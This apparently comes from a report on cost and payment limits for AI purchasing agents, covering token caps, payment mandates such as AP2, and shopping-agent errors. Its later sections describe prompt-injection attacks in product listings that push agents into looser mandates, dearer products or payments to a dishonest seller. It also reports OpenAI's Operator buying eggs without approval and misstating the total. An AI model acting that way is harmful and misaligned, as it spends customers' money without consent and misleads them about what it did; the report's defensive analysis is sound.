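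Khan also tried dividing the budget in advance among three sub-agents. With a budget of 60, each got 20, less than the 31 that each call had to reserve, so the software refused all three calls. With a budget of 100, each got 33 and all three finished. Neither version overspent. Dividing the budget is simple and safe, but if the shares are too small, it can block work that the total budget could have covered.

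Khan's software is written in Rust, a programming language that can reject code that copies a budget or uses it twice. This keeps a programmer from forgetting the lock, but a correctly written lock in another language kept spending within the budget just as well.

For larger groups, Ye and Tan propose that the sub-agents' budgets should never total more than the budget of the agent that started them. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and returning unused money to a common pool. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $0.60 of its $4 and wants three sub-agents to compare suppliers. It holds back $0.40 and gives each of them $1. If one finishes after spending $0.40, the other $0.60 goes back into the pool. A sub-agent that starts its own sub-agents must pay for them from its $1.

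Ye and Tan tested this rule on 50 research topics with a team of three agents. The sub-agents' allocations never added up to more than the total, but the rule did not guarantee that each agent would stay within its own share. The agent that used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000 was part of this experiment.

### Limits on calls, time and repetition

A limit on the number of calls is a poor substitute for a limit in dollars, though it is easy to add. All eight agent frameworks in Ye and Tan's survey offered some kind of iteration limit. On the earlier assumptions, 40 model calls cost about $3.50, but they cost $16 if each page adds 10,000 tokens to the history instead of 2,000. In Khan's tests on several providers' models, setups that limited only the number of steps exceeded the dollar budget by up to 1,395%.

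A time limit is also useful because an agent waiting for a page that never loads spends almost nothing. It might wait all day without reaching a dollar cap, while the workshop runs out of gloves. The company could allow 15 minutes for an order, not counting time spent waiting for a person's approval.

Loop detection can stop a stuck agent long before it reaches either limit. The software compares each tool call with earlier ones in the same run and halts the agent if, for example, the same request returns the same error three times. It should compare results as well as requests, because an agent may have good reason to check a delivery page repeatedly until the status changes. It also needs to catch loops of several steps, such as filling in a form, getting an error, reloading the page and starting again.

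Developers can also tell the model its budget, but this does not enforce the limit. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight. They still recommend telling the agent how much remains, because it may then write shorter replies or skip optional searches. The harness must calculate the remaining budget, and calls that exceed it must be refused regardless of the model's output.

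### Overruns in practice

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for agents and confirmed 63 reports of overspending between 2023 and early 2026. The catalogue has 110 entries, including another 47 that are mostly missing budget features and requests for them. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries. In another 22, users couldn't see what they were spending, and 11 involved work spread across several agents. Two people who sorted the entries separately agreed only moderately on the causes, so these counts are approximate.

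The catalogue shows that overruns recur in many independent projects, but not how often they happen. Khan looked for projects with budget options or complaints about cost, and issue trackers don't record the runs that went well. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without regard to cost and found relevant reports in 12 of them. The problem is therefore unlikely to be confined to a few badly built tools, but the check doesn't give a rate per run or per company.

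Most of the reported sums are small. The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days. Khan found no case in which a project fixed the fault before it cost users money.

Large companies can lose much more when nobody is watching a particular bill. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a project that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match author information with product listings, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. The project failed, and it went 860% over budget without anyone noticing for five months. These figures imply an original budget of about $190,000, so a hard cap at twice that amount would have saved more than $1.4 million.

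Amazon also had unplanned bills of $541,000 for a financial auditing tool and $134,000 for a delivery project whose overrun took more than two weeks to spot. TechSpot reports that engineers are now working on automatic limits and real-time cost tracking. Amazon objected that these were small, isolated examples. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, points out that Amazon's cloud business sells tools for controlling such costs, but the company had not used them effectively.

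A prepaid balance caps spending only if it doesn't refill automatically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, set up an account that charged a card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Jenkins discovered that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000. Many of Maxio's staff needed approval to exceed their spending limits, but Jenkins had no limit. The example company should switch off automatic refills and apply its caps to every account, including those of senior managers and testers.

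After using up its IT budget in the first quarter of 2026, Uber capped interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens, even for models that can handle a million. It also showed engineers the running cost of each session and sent simpler tasks to cheaper models. Mills reports that weekly agent requests have grown 9.4 times since February, while total AI spending has been stable since April. These are Uber's own figures, and because it made several changes at once, they don't show how much the cap contributed. They do suggest that a company can limit spending without limiting how much people use agents.

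Spending limits set with the model provider are a useful backup in case the company's own cap has a bug. Khan notes that the customer's own software can't bypass them, but they usually apply to a whole account rather than to individual runs. The purchasing agent's normal bill is about $1,050 a month, so the company could give it a separate account with a monthly limit of $1,500. Plumb's survey of runaway spending suggests that many enterprises have no such limit or have never tested it. The company should test each limit by setting it to a few cents and confirming that the agent stops.

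### When a cap stops useful work

Tight limits can save a lot on computing and still leave the company worse off. In Ye and Tan's main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 problems and another reviewed it. With six rounds of revision and no token limit, the agents used an average of 34,606 tokens. Limits of three rounds and 50,000 tokens cut that by 90%, to 3,461, but the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in success was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

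The token cap probably contributed little to the difference, since average use was far below 50,000 tokens. The agents with limits also received messages about their budget and had fewer rounds to revise their code. Without limits, token use varied so much that a few very long runs probably account for a large part of the difference. The experiment used small Gemini models from 2025, and stronger models may need fewer rounds to succeed.

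For the purchasing agent, a 90% cut in model costs would save about $945 a month. If 142 more of its 2,000 orders (7.1%) failed, employees would have to place them by hand at a cost of $852, leaving a saving of about $93. If those 142 orders were instead wrong purchases at $60 each, the company would lose about $8,500, roughly nine times the saving.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Ye and Tan gave agents 50 logic puzzles under different settings. The agents solved 70% with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% with 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning. They ran out of time in 26% of runs under the first setting and 10% under the second. Both differences are 16 percentage points, so the short deadline may explain much of the lower success rate.

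Limits can also help an agent finish a task. In another of their experiments, agents wrote messages for 24 crisis scenarios. One agent without limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the agent with limits finished the same task. Overall, limits and a clear quality target reduced token use by 23%, with no significant difference in quality.

When a run approaches its cap, the money already spent is gone whether the agent continues or not. The company should compare the cost of finishing with what finishing would save. If a correct order saves an employee $6 of work, it is worth continuing when

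expected further cost < chance of success × $6

In the trial data, 45 runs went past $2. Letting them continue to $4 cost another $1.20 each on average, and 26 of them (58%) finished correctly within that limit. Since a correct run saves $6, continuing was worth about $3.50 per run, more than it cost. Only 3 of the 15 runs that went past $4 finished correctly, so continuing was worth $1.20 per run but cost another $15 on average. A forecast that updates during the run could be used to check whether each order's expected saving still exceeds its expected further cost, within a fixed maximum.

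If the budget runs out before action 9, the payment, an employee can take over the full basket and finish the order in a minute or two, but if it runs out just afterwards, the order is left half done, with a payment missing from the books. On the earlier assumptions, the four model calls after the payment cost about $0.21. The software should set aside at least that much, with a margin for errors, before it lets the agent pay. If there isn't enough left, it should stop the run before the payment.

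## Giving an agent limited authority to pay

The $4 cap limits the computing cost of an order, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying $20,000 for gloves at action 9. The company also needs a limit on the payment itself, preferably one that a bank, card company or supplier enforces.

Online payment systems mostly assume that a person presses "buy". Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, points out that these systems offer little support for giving software a limited authority to pay. When an agent enters the company's card number at a supplier's checkout, the bank can check the number, the billing address and perhaps a code sent to someone's phone, but it can't tell whether the workshop manager asked for 8 boxes or 800.

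Subscriptions and direct debits already allow payments without a person at the screen. The customer agrees in advance and the seller decides when to charge, but the customer has already chosen the seller and knows roughly what the charges will be. A purchasing agent may choose the seller, the goods and the amount when the person who made the request is no longer present.

### Cards, wallets and mandates

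The simplest arrangement is a *stored card*. If the card has $50,000 of credit left, the agent can spend all of it at any shop that accepts the card, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent.

A *restricted card number* draws on the same account but works only under conditions the company sets. For the gloves, the company's software could request a number that works once, at the approved supplier, for up to $165, until the end of the day. The card issuer refuses any other charge, regardless of what the agent does. The number looks like an ordinary card to the supplier. If the supplier ships the order in two parcels and charges for each, the issuer will refuse the second charge because the number is single-use. The issuer also normally sees the seller and the total but not the goods, so it would approve a $150 charge for latex gloves.

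A *prepaid wallet* limits total spending to its balance, if it doesn't refill automatically. A normal day's 95 orders cost about $14,250, so the company could load $15,000 each morning. The payment for the order of 800 boxes at $20,000 would fail, but a payment for 500 boxes at $12,500 would go through.

A *mandate* is a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy or pay, and under what conditions. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Any change to the record makes the signature invalid. A mandate can limit which goods the agent buys as well as how much it spends.

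| | Limits each order | Limits the total | Limits the supplier | Limits the goods | Works with existing checkouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card | Only by the credit left | Yes, by the credit limit | No | No | Yes |
| Restricted card number | Yes | Only with a limit on the account behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prepaid wallet | Only by the balance | Yes | Depends on the wallet | No | Where the supplier accepts it |
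| Signed mandate | Yes | Only if someone keeps a running total | Yes | Yes, by product code | No, the supplier must support it |

The company can combine these by linking restricted card numbers to an account with a daily limit. That would control which supplier the agent can pay, the size of each order and the daily total, and the supplier would not have to change anything.

### How AP2 works

The most detailed public design for mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. Version 0.2 added payments made while the user is away, as Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

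| Role | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The purchasing agent | Finds the goods, fills the basket and presents the mandates |
| Trusted surface | An approval screen in the finance system | Shows a person the terms and obtains a signature |
| Credential provider | The company's card provider or digital wallet | Checks the authority to pay and releases payment details limited to this purchase |
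| Merchant | The glove supplier | Guarantees the price and stock, and checks the authority to buy |
| Merchant payment processor | The supplier's payment company | Checks that the payment details belong to this purchase and takes the money |

One organisation can play several or all of the roles, which is convenient but makes the checks less independent. If the agent's developer also runs the approval screen and the wallet, one fault or break-in at that firm could affect all three.

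AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The *Checkout Mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The *Payment Mandate* covers how much it may pay and by what means, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions, such as "nitrile gloves from either of these suppliers". A closed mandate authorises one finished basket at its final price.

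If the manager is present, the agent fills the basket first and the manager signs the closed mandates. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout can often do the same job, since a person approves the final purchase either way. The protocol is more useful when the manager is away:

1. **Draft.** The agent turns the manager's request into an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. **Sign.** The trusted surface shows the terms to the manager, who confirms with a fingerprint, for example. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so nobody without the agent's secret key can use them.
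3. **Shop.** The agent fills a basket. The supplier returns a signed statement of the items, the price and the terms.
4. **Close.** The agent's software writes closed mandates for this basket and signs them with the agent's key. Both contain a hash, a short code calculated from the supplier's statement, so neither works for a different basket.
5. **Get payment details.** The credential provider compares the closed Payment Mandate with the open one. If it meets every condition, the provider releases a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for this purchase.
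6. **Buy.** The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the supplier, which checks that the basket hasn't changed and meets the manager's conditions.
7. **Pay.** The supplier's payment processor checks that the token matches the basket, then takes the payment.
8. **Confirm.** The supplier returns a signed Checkout Receipt with the order number. The processor returns a signed Payment Receipt to the agent and the credential provider, and to the card network if one is involved.

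If a check fails, the receipt carries an error instead. A supplier or provider that doesn't recognise one of the conditions must treat that condition as failed, and can ask for the manager to approve the purchase directly. The receipts also identify the exact mandates they were issued for, which makes them useful evidence in a dispute.

### Why ordinary code must do the checking

A product page could contain a hidden message that the buyer has approved an upgrade to $2,000, and a language model might act on it. Code that compares $2,000 with a $200 limit would reject the payment whatever the page contains.

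AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. All checks must therefore run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. This applies even if the supplier or card provider communicates through an agent. The trusted surface must not use a language model.

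The agent's secret key needs the same protection. AP2 suggests that the model propose a closed mandate through a tool call and that ordinary code check the mandate before signing it. The model should never hold the key. It also must not be able to alter the receipts, because a manipulated model could otherwise fake a rejection and use the mandate again.

Deterministic code can still contain mistakes, and AP2's documentation could cause one because it is inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, so a full sample mandate shows $200 as 20000. But a shorter example of the same rule uses 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents. For total budgets, the documentation gives no unit, and its example is 1000.00. If the company's software wrote a $200 budget as 20000 and the card provider read it as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high. Before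 using real money, the company should confirm that a payment of $200.00 succeeds and one of $200.01 fails.

### A mandate for the glove order

In plain words, a pair of open mandates for the gloves might read:

> The purchasing agent may place one order for six boxes of medium nitrile gloves, product code N-20 or N-35, from Supplier A or Supplier B. It may pay that supplier up to $200 in total, including delivery and tax, with the company card ending in 0731. This permission ends one hour after signing, and no other agent may use it.

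The $200 limit and one-hour lifetime match AP2's sample. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish, and one hour is ample for an order that takes at most 15 minutes.

| Condition | Mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Named suppliers | Both | Supplier and credential provider |
| Product code and quantity | Checkout | Supplier |
| $200 maximum and choice of card | Payment | Credential provider, and the card network if involved |
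| One hour, this agent only | Both | Everyone who receives the mandate |

Only the supplier checks the goods against the mandate, because AP2 hides the basket from the card provider to protect the buyer's privacy. The supplier profits from the sale, so the company's signing software should compare the product codes too. Neither check will catch a mistake in the mandate itself. If the agent enters the code for latex gloves by mistake and the manager signs without noticing, the order will satisfy every condition.

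The $200 limit is also loose for a $150 order of gloves. The signing software can apply a tighter limit, such as the purchase order amount plus 10%, which is $165 for this order. Orders above $200 need a mandate with a higher limit, though the largest should still go to a person.

A separate mandate for each order means 2,000 signatures a month. If one finance clerk signed them all, about 95 a day, this would recreate the approval queue the company wanted to avoid. It would be better for each manager to sign when making the request, while the details are fresh. At ten seconds each, the signatures would take about $200 of staff time a month. Finance can still control the card and the list of suppliers from which managers can approve purchases.

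### A limit on each order doesn't cap the month

If the agent spends the full $200 on each of its 2,000 monthly orders, the total is $400,000. That is a third more than the normal $300,000, even though every order is within its mandate. If the company automates the signatures and a fault causes 3,000 orders, the total could reach $600,000.

AP2 lets a user set a total budget by allowing the agent to reuse one Payment Mandate, with limits on the number of uses and the total amount. The company could sign one mandate a month for up to 2,000 orders, with limits of $200 per order and $300,000 in total. But a stolen or misused mandate would then remain valid for weeks. AP2's rule on goods also requires each basket to match the whole list, so a list can't be divided between several baskets. A monthly mandate for varied supplies would therefore have to omit the list of goods.

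Someone must also keep the running total. For each payment, the check is:

amount of this payment + total already approved ≤ budget

AP2 requires this calculation but doesn't name a party to keep the total. Several could try, but each sees only some of the payments:

| Who keeps the total | What it can count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's signing software | Every order it signs | Purchases that bypass it, such as one with a stored card |
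| A supplier | Its own sales | Orders from other suppliers |
| The credential provider | Payments it releases | Payments through another provider |
| The card network | Payments on its cards | Other networks and bank transfers |

The credential provider is the best placed of the outside parties because it must check the Payment Mandate before releasing the payment details. But if the mandate allows cards from two providers and each counts only its own payments, each could approve $300,000.

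The card industry has recognised the problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases fit the budget and a fourth exceeds it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. In September 2026, EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft framework for "Intent Services" (EMVCo, 2026). Shops, banks and card networks could use these to look up and update a shared record of what the customer has authorised. The framework was open for comment until 30 September, and nobody has to adopt it yet.

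A running total can also go wrong when a mandate changes. Dakota, a payment software company, separates the limit on each payment from the shared budget for a period, and checks both when the payment goes out. The budget includes its customers' own fees, so a $100 payment with a $10 fee uses $110. Until Dakota changed its system, customers could raise a limit only by cancelling a mandate and creating a new one, which reset the agent's spending to zero. In Dakota's example of the new method, an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 when the customer raises the limit to 20,000. The agent then has 11,000 left, whereas a replacement mandate would have given it another 20,000.

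The example company would run into the same problem 2,000 times a month, because AP2 counts a budget separately for each mandate. The company should attach the total to the agent or the card account, so that it remains after a mandate expires.

A daily limit of $18,000 would cover a normal day's spending of $14,250 and stop a runaway agent after 90 orders of $200. Over 21 working days it would allow $378,000, so the company also needs a monthly limit, perhaps $330,000. Its software can enforce both limits as it does for model calls, by reserving the money for each payment before it signs the closed mandate. If no receipt arrives, the money stays reserved until someone finds out whether the payment went through. The card issuer should enforce the same limits on the account, in case the company's software fails.

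### Who can stop an agent using a mandate twice

Suppose the agent fills baskets at Suppliers A and B, then signs a closed mandate for each under the same open mandate. Each supplier sees a valid order for six boxes, but the company gets 12 and could pay up to $400. If the agent did this with 20 approved suppliers, it could cost the company $4,000 within the hour.

Under AP2, a shopping agent that has presented a mandate must not present another until it receives a signed rejection of the first. This applies even if the connection drops and the agent receives no response after paying. The exception is a mandate in which the user has expressly allowed repeated payments.

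The rule is weak because it relies on the agent's side to follow it. One passage in AP2 assigns the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, meaning the language model, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. This may be a drafting error, because other passages recommend that ordinary code guard the key. The company should follow those passages and have its signing software record each open mandate as used before it signs anything.

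That protects the company against a manipulated model but not against an attacker who controls the signing software. Outside enforcement has to come from someone who sees both payments. The two suppliers can't provide it because neither knows about the other's order. The credential provider can if both payments go through it, and the card network may be able to as well. AP2 allows credential providers, card networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates or cancel earlier payment tokens, but doesn't require them to.

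The company should therefore ask its card provider to state in writing whether it refuses a second purchase under the same mandate. The company can check the answer by submitting two orders at the same moment in the provider's test system. If the provider accepts both, the company can name a single-use card number in the mandate as the only permitted means of payment, and the issuer will then refuse the second charge.

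### What the other schemes prove

**Mastercard's Verifiable Intent** is the closest to AP2, and Mastercard developed it with Google. Kaushik describes AP2 as the layer that defines what the user has allowed and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft, builds the proof in three layers:

1. The credential provider certifies that a key on the user's device belongs to the cardholder. This lasts about a year.
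2. The user signs the conditions for the agent with that key. If the agent is to act alone, this lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final purchase, which remains valid for about five minutes. The payment half goes to the card network and the basket half to the merchant, with a matching code in each.

The last layer expires quickly, so a stolen final authorisation is nearly useless. But the second layer lasts far longer than the hour the glove order needs, which makes a monthly total even more important. The draft separates conditions that software can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. If "nitrile" appears only in a description, the scheme will not stop the agent from buying latex gloves.

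**Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol**, introduced in October 2025, mainly lets a shop identify the agent visiting its website. The agent signs its requests, and the shop checks the signature against the public keys of agents Visa has approved. This could help with suppliers that block automated visitors because they can't tell a customer's agent from a malicious program. But a recognised agent can still order the wrong quantity, so the business using it still needs a spending limit.

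**The Agentic Commerce Protocol**, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, connects a chatbot to a shop's checkout. In the original design, the shop sends the basket and price to ChatGPT and the user confirms the purchase there. The payment company then issues a token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The token works much like a restricted card number. It gives the shop and its payment processor good evidence that they may take the money, but it doesn't carry a signed list of what the user wanted.

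**x402**, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, suits small purchases of data and computing. It uses "402 Payment Required", a long-neglected code in the web's basic protocol. When an agent requests a paid page, the server replies with the code, a price and an address for payment. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, usually of a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar), and the agent requests the page again. The seller can tell that the wallet's key authorised the payment, but not whether a person wanted the purchase. Blockchain transfers are normally final, with no card issuer to reverse them. AP2 offers sample code that combines its mandates with x402 payments, which would add proof of the conditions the user set.

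| Scheme | What it proves | To whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The purchase fits conditions the user signed | Merchant, credential provider, processor, sometimes the network | Who keeps a running total |
| Verifiable Intent | The same, traced back to an identified cardholder | Merchant and card network | Whether the goods match a description |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The visitor is an approved agent | Merchant | Whether the purchase is within a budget |
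| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The shop may charge up to a set amount | Merchant and its processor | What the user asked for, beyond the basket they confirmed |
| x402 | The wallet's key approved this transfer | Seller | Whether a person authorised the purchase |

A company might well need two of these at once, for example Visa's signature to get into a supplier's website and a mandate to limit what the agent buys there.

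### Adoption by late 2026

In April 2026 Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to FIDO Alliance (2026), a payments group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing standards for purchases by agents. A second group, whose first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how people delegate actions to agents and how agents sign in. The work has broad backing because competing card networks and AI companies are involved. But FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation to evaluate and develop further, so a company that builds on AP2 v0.2 should expect changes.

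Company support for agent payments is much better documented than actual use. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Verifiable Intent with endorsements from Google, IBM and payment companies including Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay. Neither that announcement nor those from FIDO and EMVCo gave a figure for completed purchases. AP2's sample programs simulate payment companies instead of moving real money. Consumers are also hesitant to let agents pay. In a survey reported in *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026), 56% would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

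The schemes are still multiplying and changing. In November Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises merchants not to wait for one. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are preparing for several protocols to coexist by trying to make their systems work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

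For now, the example company can't count on its glove supplier to read a mandate. It can still write one for each order and have its own software check the supplier, product code, quantity and price before releasing a restricted card number. The supplier then needs only its existing card checkout. If the supplier later adopts AP2 or a successor, the company can pass on the conditions it has already written.

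## When an authorised payment is not what the customer wanted

In 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged it in to several grocery services, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip, delivery and other fees brought the bill to $31.43, although Operator reported the total as $19.68. Fowler had asked only for a search and learned of the purchase from a phone alert, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

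In its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI had said that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests this was not the only case.

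Instacart and the card company had little reason to refuse the payment, because it came from Fowler's account and used a saved card. Requiring a signed mandate would have helped, since Fowler hadn't agreed to buy anything. But if Fowler had signed one for a dozen eggs at up to $35, the same purchase would have met every condition. A signature is evidence of what the customer approved, but it doesn't establish that the agent understood the request or chose well.

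### Misread requests and wrong quantities

In November 2026 an agent ordered 72 eggs for the investor Matt Smith when it was supposed to buy the groceries on a photographed list, which did not include eggs. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent first suggested it had misread a line, then conceded that it had no reason for ordering the four cartons. An agent's explanation after a purchase may be only a guess, so the company needs to record the request and the basket before payment.

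Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, compare the two with ordinary code:

precision = requested units in the basket / all units in the basket

recall = requested units in the basket / all units requested

If a manager asks for six boxes of nitrile gloves and the agent adds eight to the basket, precision is 75% and recall is 100%. If it adds four, precision is 100% and recall is 67%. If it adds six boxes of latex gloves instead, both are zero.

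In one study, eight models with downloadable weights each handled 160 simulated conversations, most of them shopping trips through a catalogue of 10,000 products. Some agents bought too much, while others searched badly or did too little, and a single success rate did not show these differences. Two agents made false statements about prices, stock and totals at the same rate, but one made unsupported claims about product features four times as often as the other. An agent that is careful with numbers may therefore still be wrong about product features, such as a glove's material.

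Other errors start in the conversation with the customer. *RealWorldShop* (2026) lists common weaknesses of shopping agents, including failing to ask a necessary question, recommending products that no longer fit after the customer changes the request, and claiming without evidence that a part is compatible. If the manager writes only "gloves, medium", the agent should ask about the material before it shops.

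### Preferences that nobody asked for

Several products often fit a request, and the agent has to choose between them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random and varied prices, ratings and badges to measure the effect of each on the agent's choice.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose a typical product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain list of data made much difference. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the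 bottom one.

The agents also missed small savings. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 bought a more expensive one about 9% of the time. The agents did much better with explicit instructions, and the newest models in the study almost never broke a stated budget or chose the wrong colour or brand, which is a good reason to write down the manager's preferences.

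Later tests suggest that stronger models base their choices more on the products. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small models picked the first option at least 88% of the time, whatever it was. The other 23 took account of the hotels' features but weighted them very differently. From the same options, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393. Even within the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model would pay almost five times as much as the largest for an extra point in the review score.

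Position still matters when options are similar. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which tested how agents choose software tools rather than goods, GPT-5.4-mini almost always took the first of two neutral listings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually took the second. This does no harm if the two are equally good. A more useful measure for a buyer is how much extra an agent will pay for a product because of its position. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) put this at no more than 3.2% of the price for models that respond to price, and 14% for GPT-4o mini. The models tested were mostly older ones. The bias became almost total when agents worked from images of the page, as many browser agents do.

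An extra 3.2% on every order would cost the example company $9,600 a month, nearly seven times the $1,400 it loses on failed orders when the agent is 99.9% reliable per action. This is an upper estimate, because the product the agent favours is often not the more expensive one. But a test that marks any suitable gloves within the budget as correct would miss this loss. The company can show the agent the same options in two different sequences and have ordinary code pick the cheaper product if the agent's choices differ. The additional model call costs about three cents.

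### Taking the first offer

Some agents negotiate with sellers instead of reading a page. Microsoft researchers simulated such a market in which 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents, in one version restaurants and in another building contractors. Each customer's agent could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, measured how well each customer did as

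benefit = value of the order × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A cheap meal from a restaurant without the requested parking therefore leaves the customer worse off than no meal.

A business's position in the search results had little effect on the strongest models' choices, but every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted that offer in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. Sellers could gain more from replying quickly than from lowering their prices.

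More choice also made the results worse. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer searches bring in more poor offers, which the agents then accept too early. Software outside the model can prevent this by holding back all offers until a deadline, discarding those that don't meet the request and sorting the rest by total price.

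The model an agent runs on also affects the price it can negotiate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week. Buyers whose agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 paid an average of $2.45 less for the same item than those whose agent ran on the smaller Haiku 4.5, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

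### Sellers who write for agents

A seller can take advantage of these preferences without lying. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to shopping agents, without inventing features. The product's share of sales rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, in one case by 23.6 percentage points. The change had no clear effect in the rest.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether businesses could manipulate agents with fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models were vulnerable to several, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

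Mandates don't prevent this kind of manipulation, because the seller's text influences the agent before anyone signs the purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2, Google's payment protocol, across five phases of a purchase and five ways of arranging the agents and their tools. It rates eight of them as high severity in at least one arrangement. The rating averages a standard score for software flaws with a score for features that make agents riskier, such as acting alone, and doesn't measure how often attacks happen. The researchers found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-severity threats.

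In one demonstration, a customer wants a camera for no more than $50. The seller's terms and price data suggest that the purchase may need a limit of $80 and that the payee will be decided at checkout. The agent writes these looser conditions into the mandate. A second agent is supposed to object, but a change to its instructions has made it more lenient. The customer sees no warning and signs the mandate. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

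Aviv and colleagues recommend that nothing a seller writes should be able to raise a limit or remove a restriction. Fixed rules outside the model should compare the mandate with the original request. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and warn the customer if the mandate doesn't restrict who can receive the money.

### Three attacks on AP2's sample agent

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how often such manipulation works. They attacked one of the sample shopping agents that Google publishes with AP2, using only text in product listings:

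| What the attack changes | Success rate | Scenarios | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another customer's payment methods | 90% | 50 | 79–96% |
| The basket no longer matches what the shop displayed | 56% | 50 | 42–69% |
| The agent chooses a dearer product | 73.3% | 90 | 63–81% |

The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agent's default model, and the third is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The third attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time against the older model, so the upgrade made the agent more vulnerable to it. The first two rates come from a third round of rewording the attacks. In the first round, those attacks succeeded 32% and 14% of the time. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker can achieve and is not an estimate of how often ordinary shoppers would be affected.

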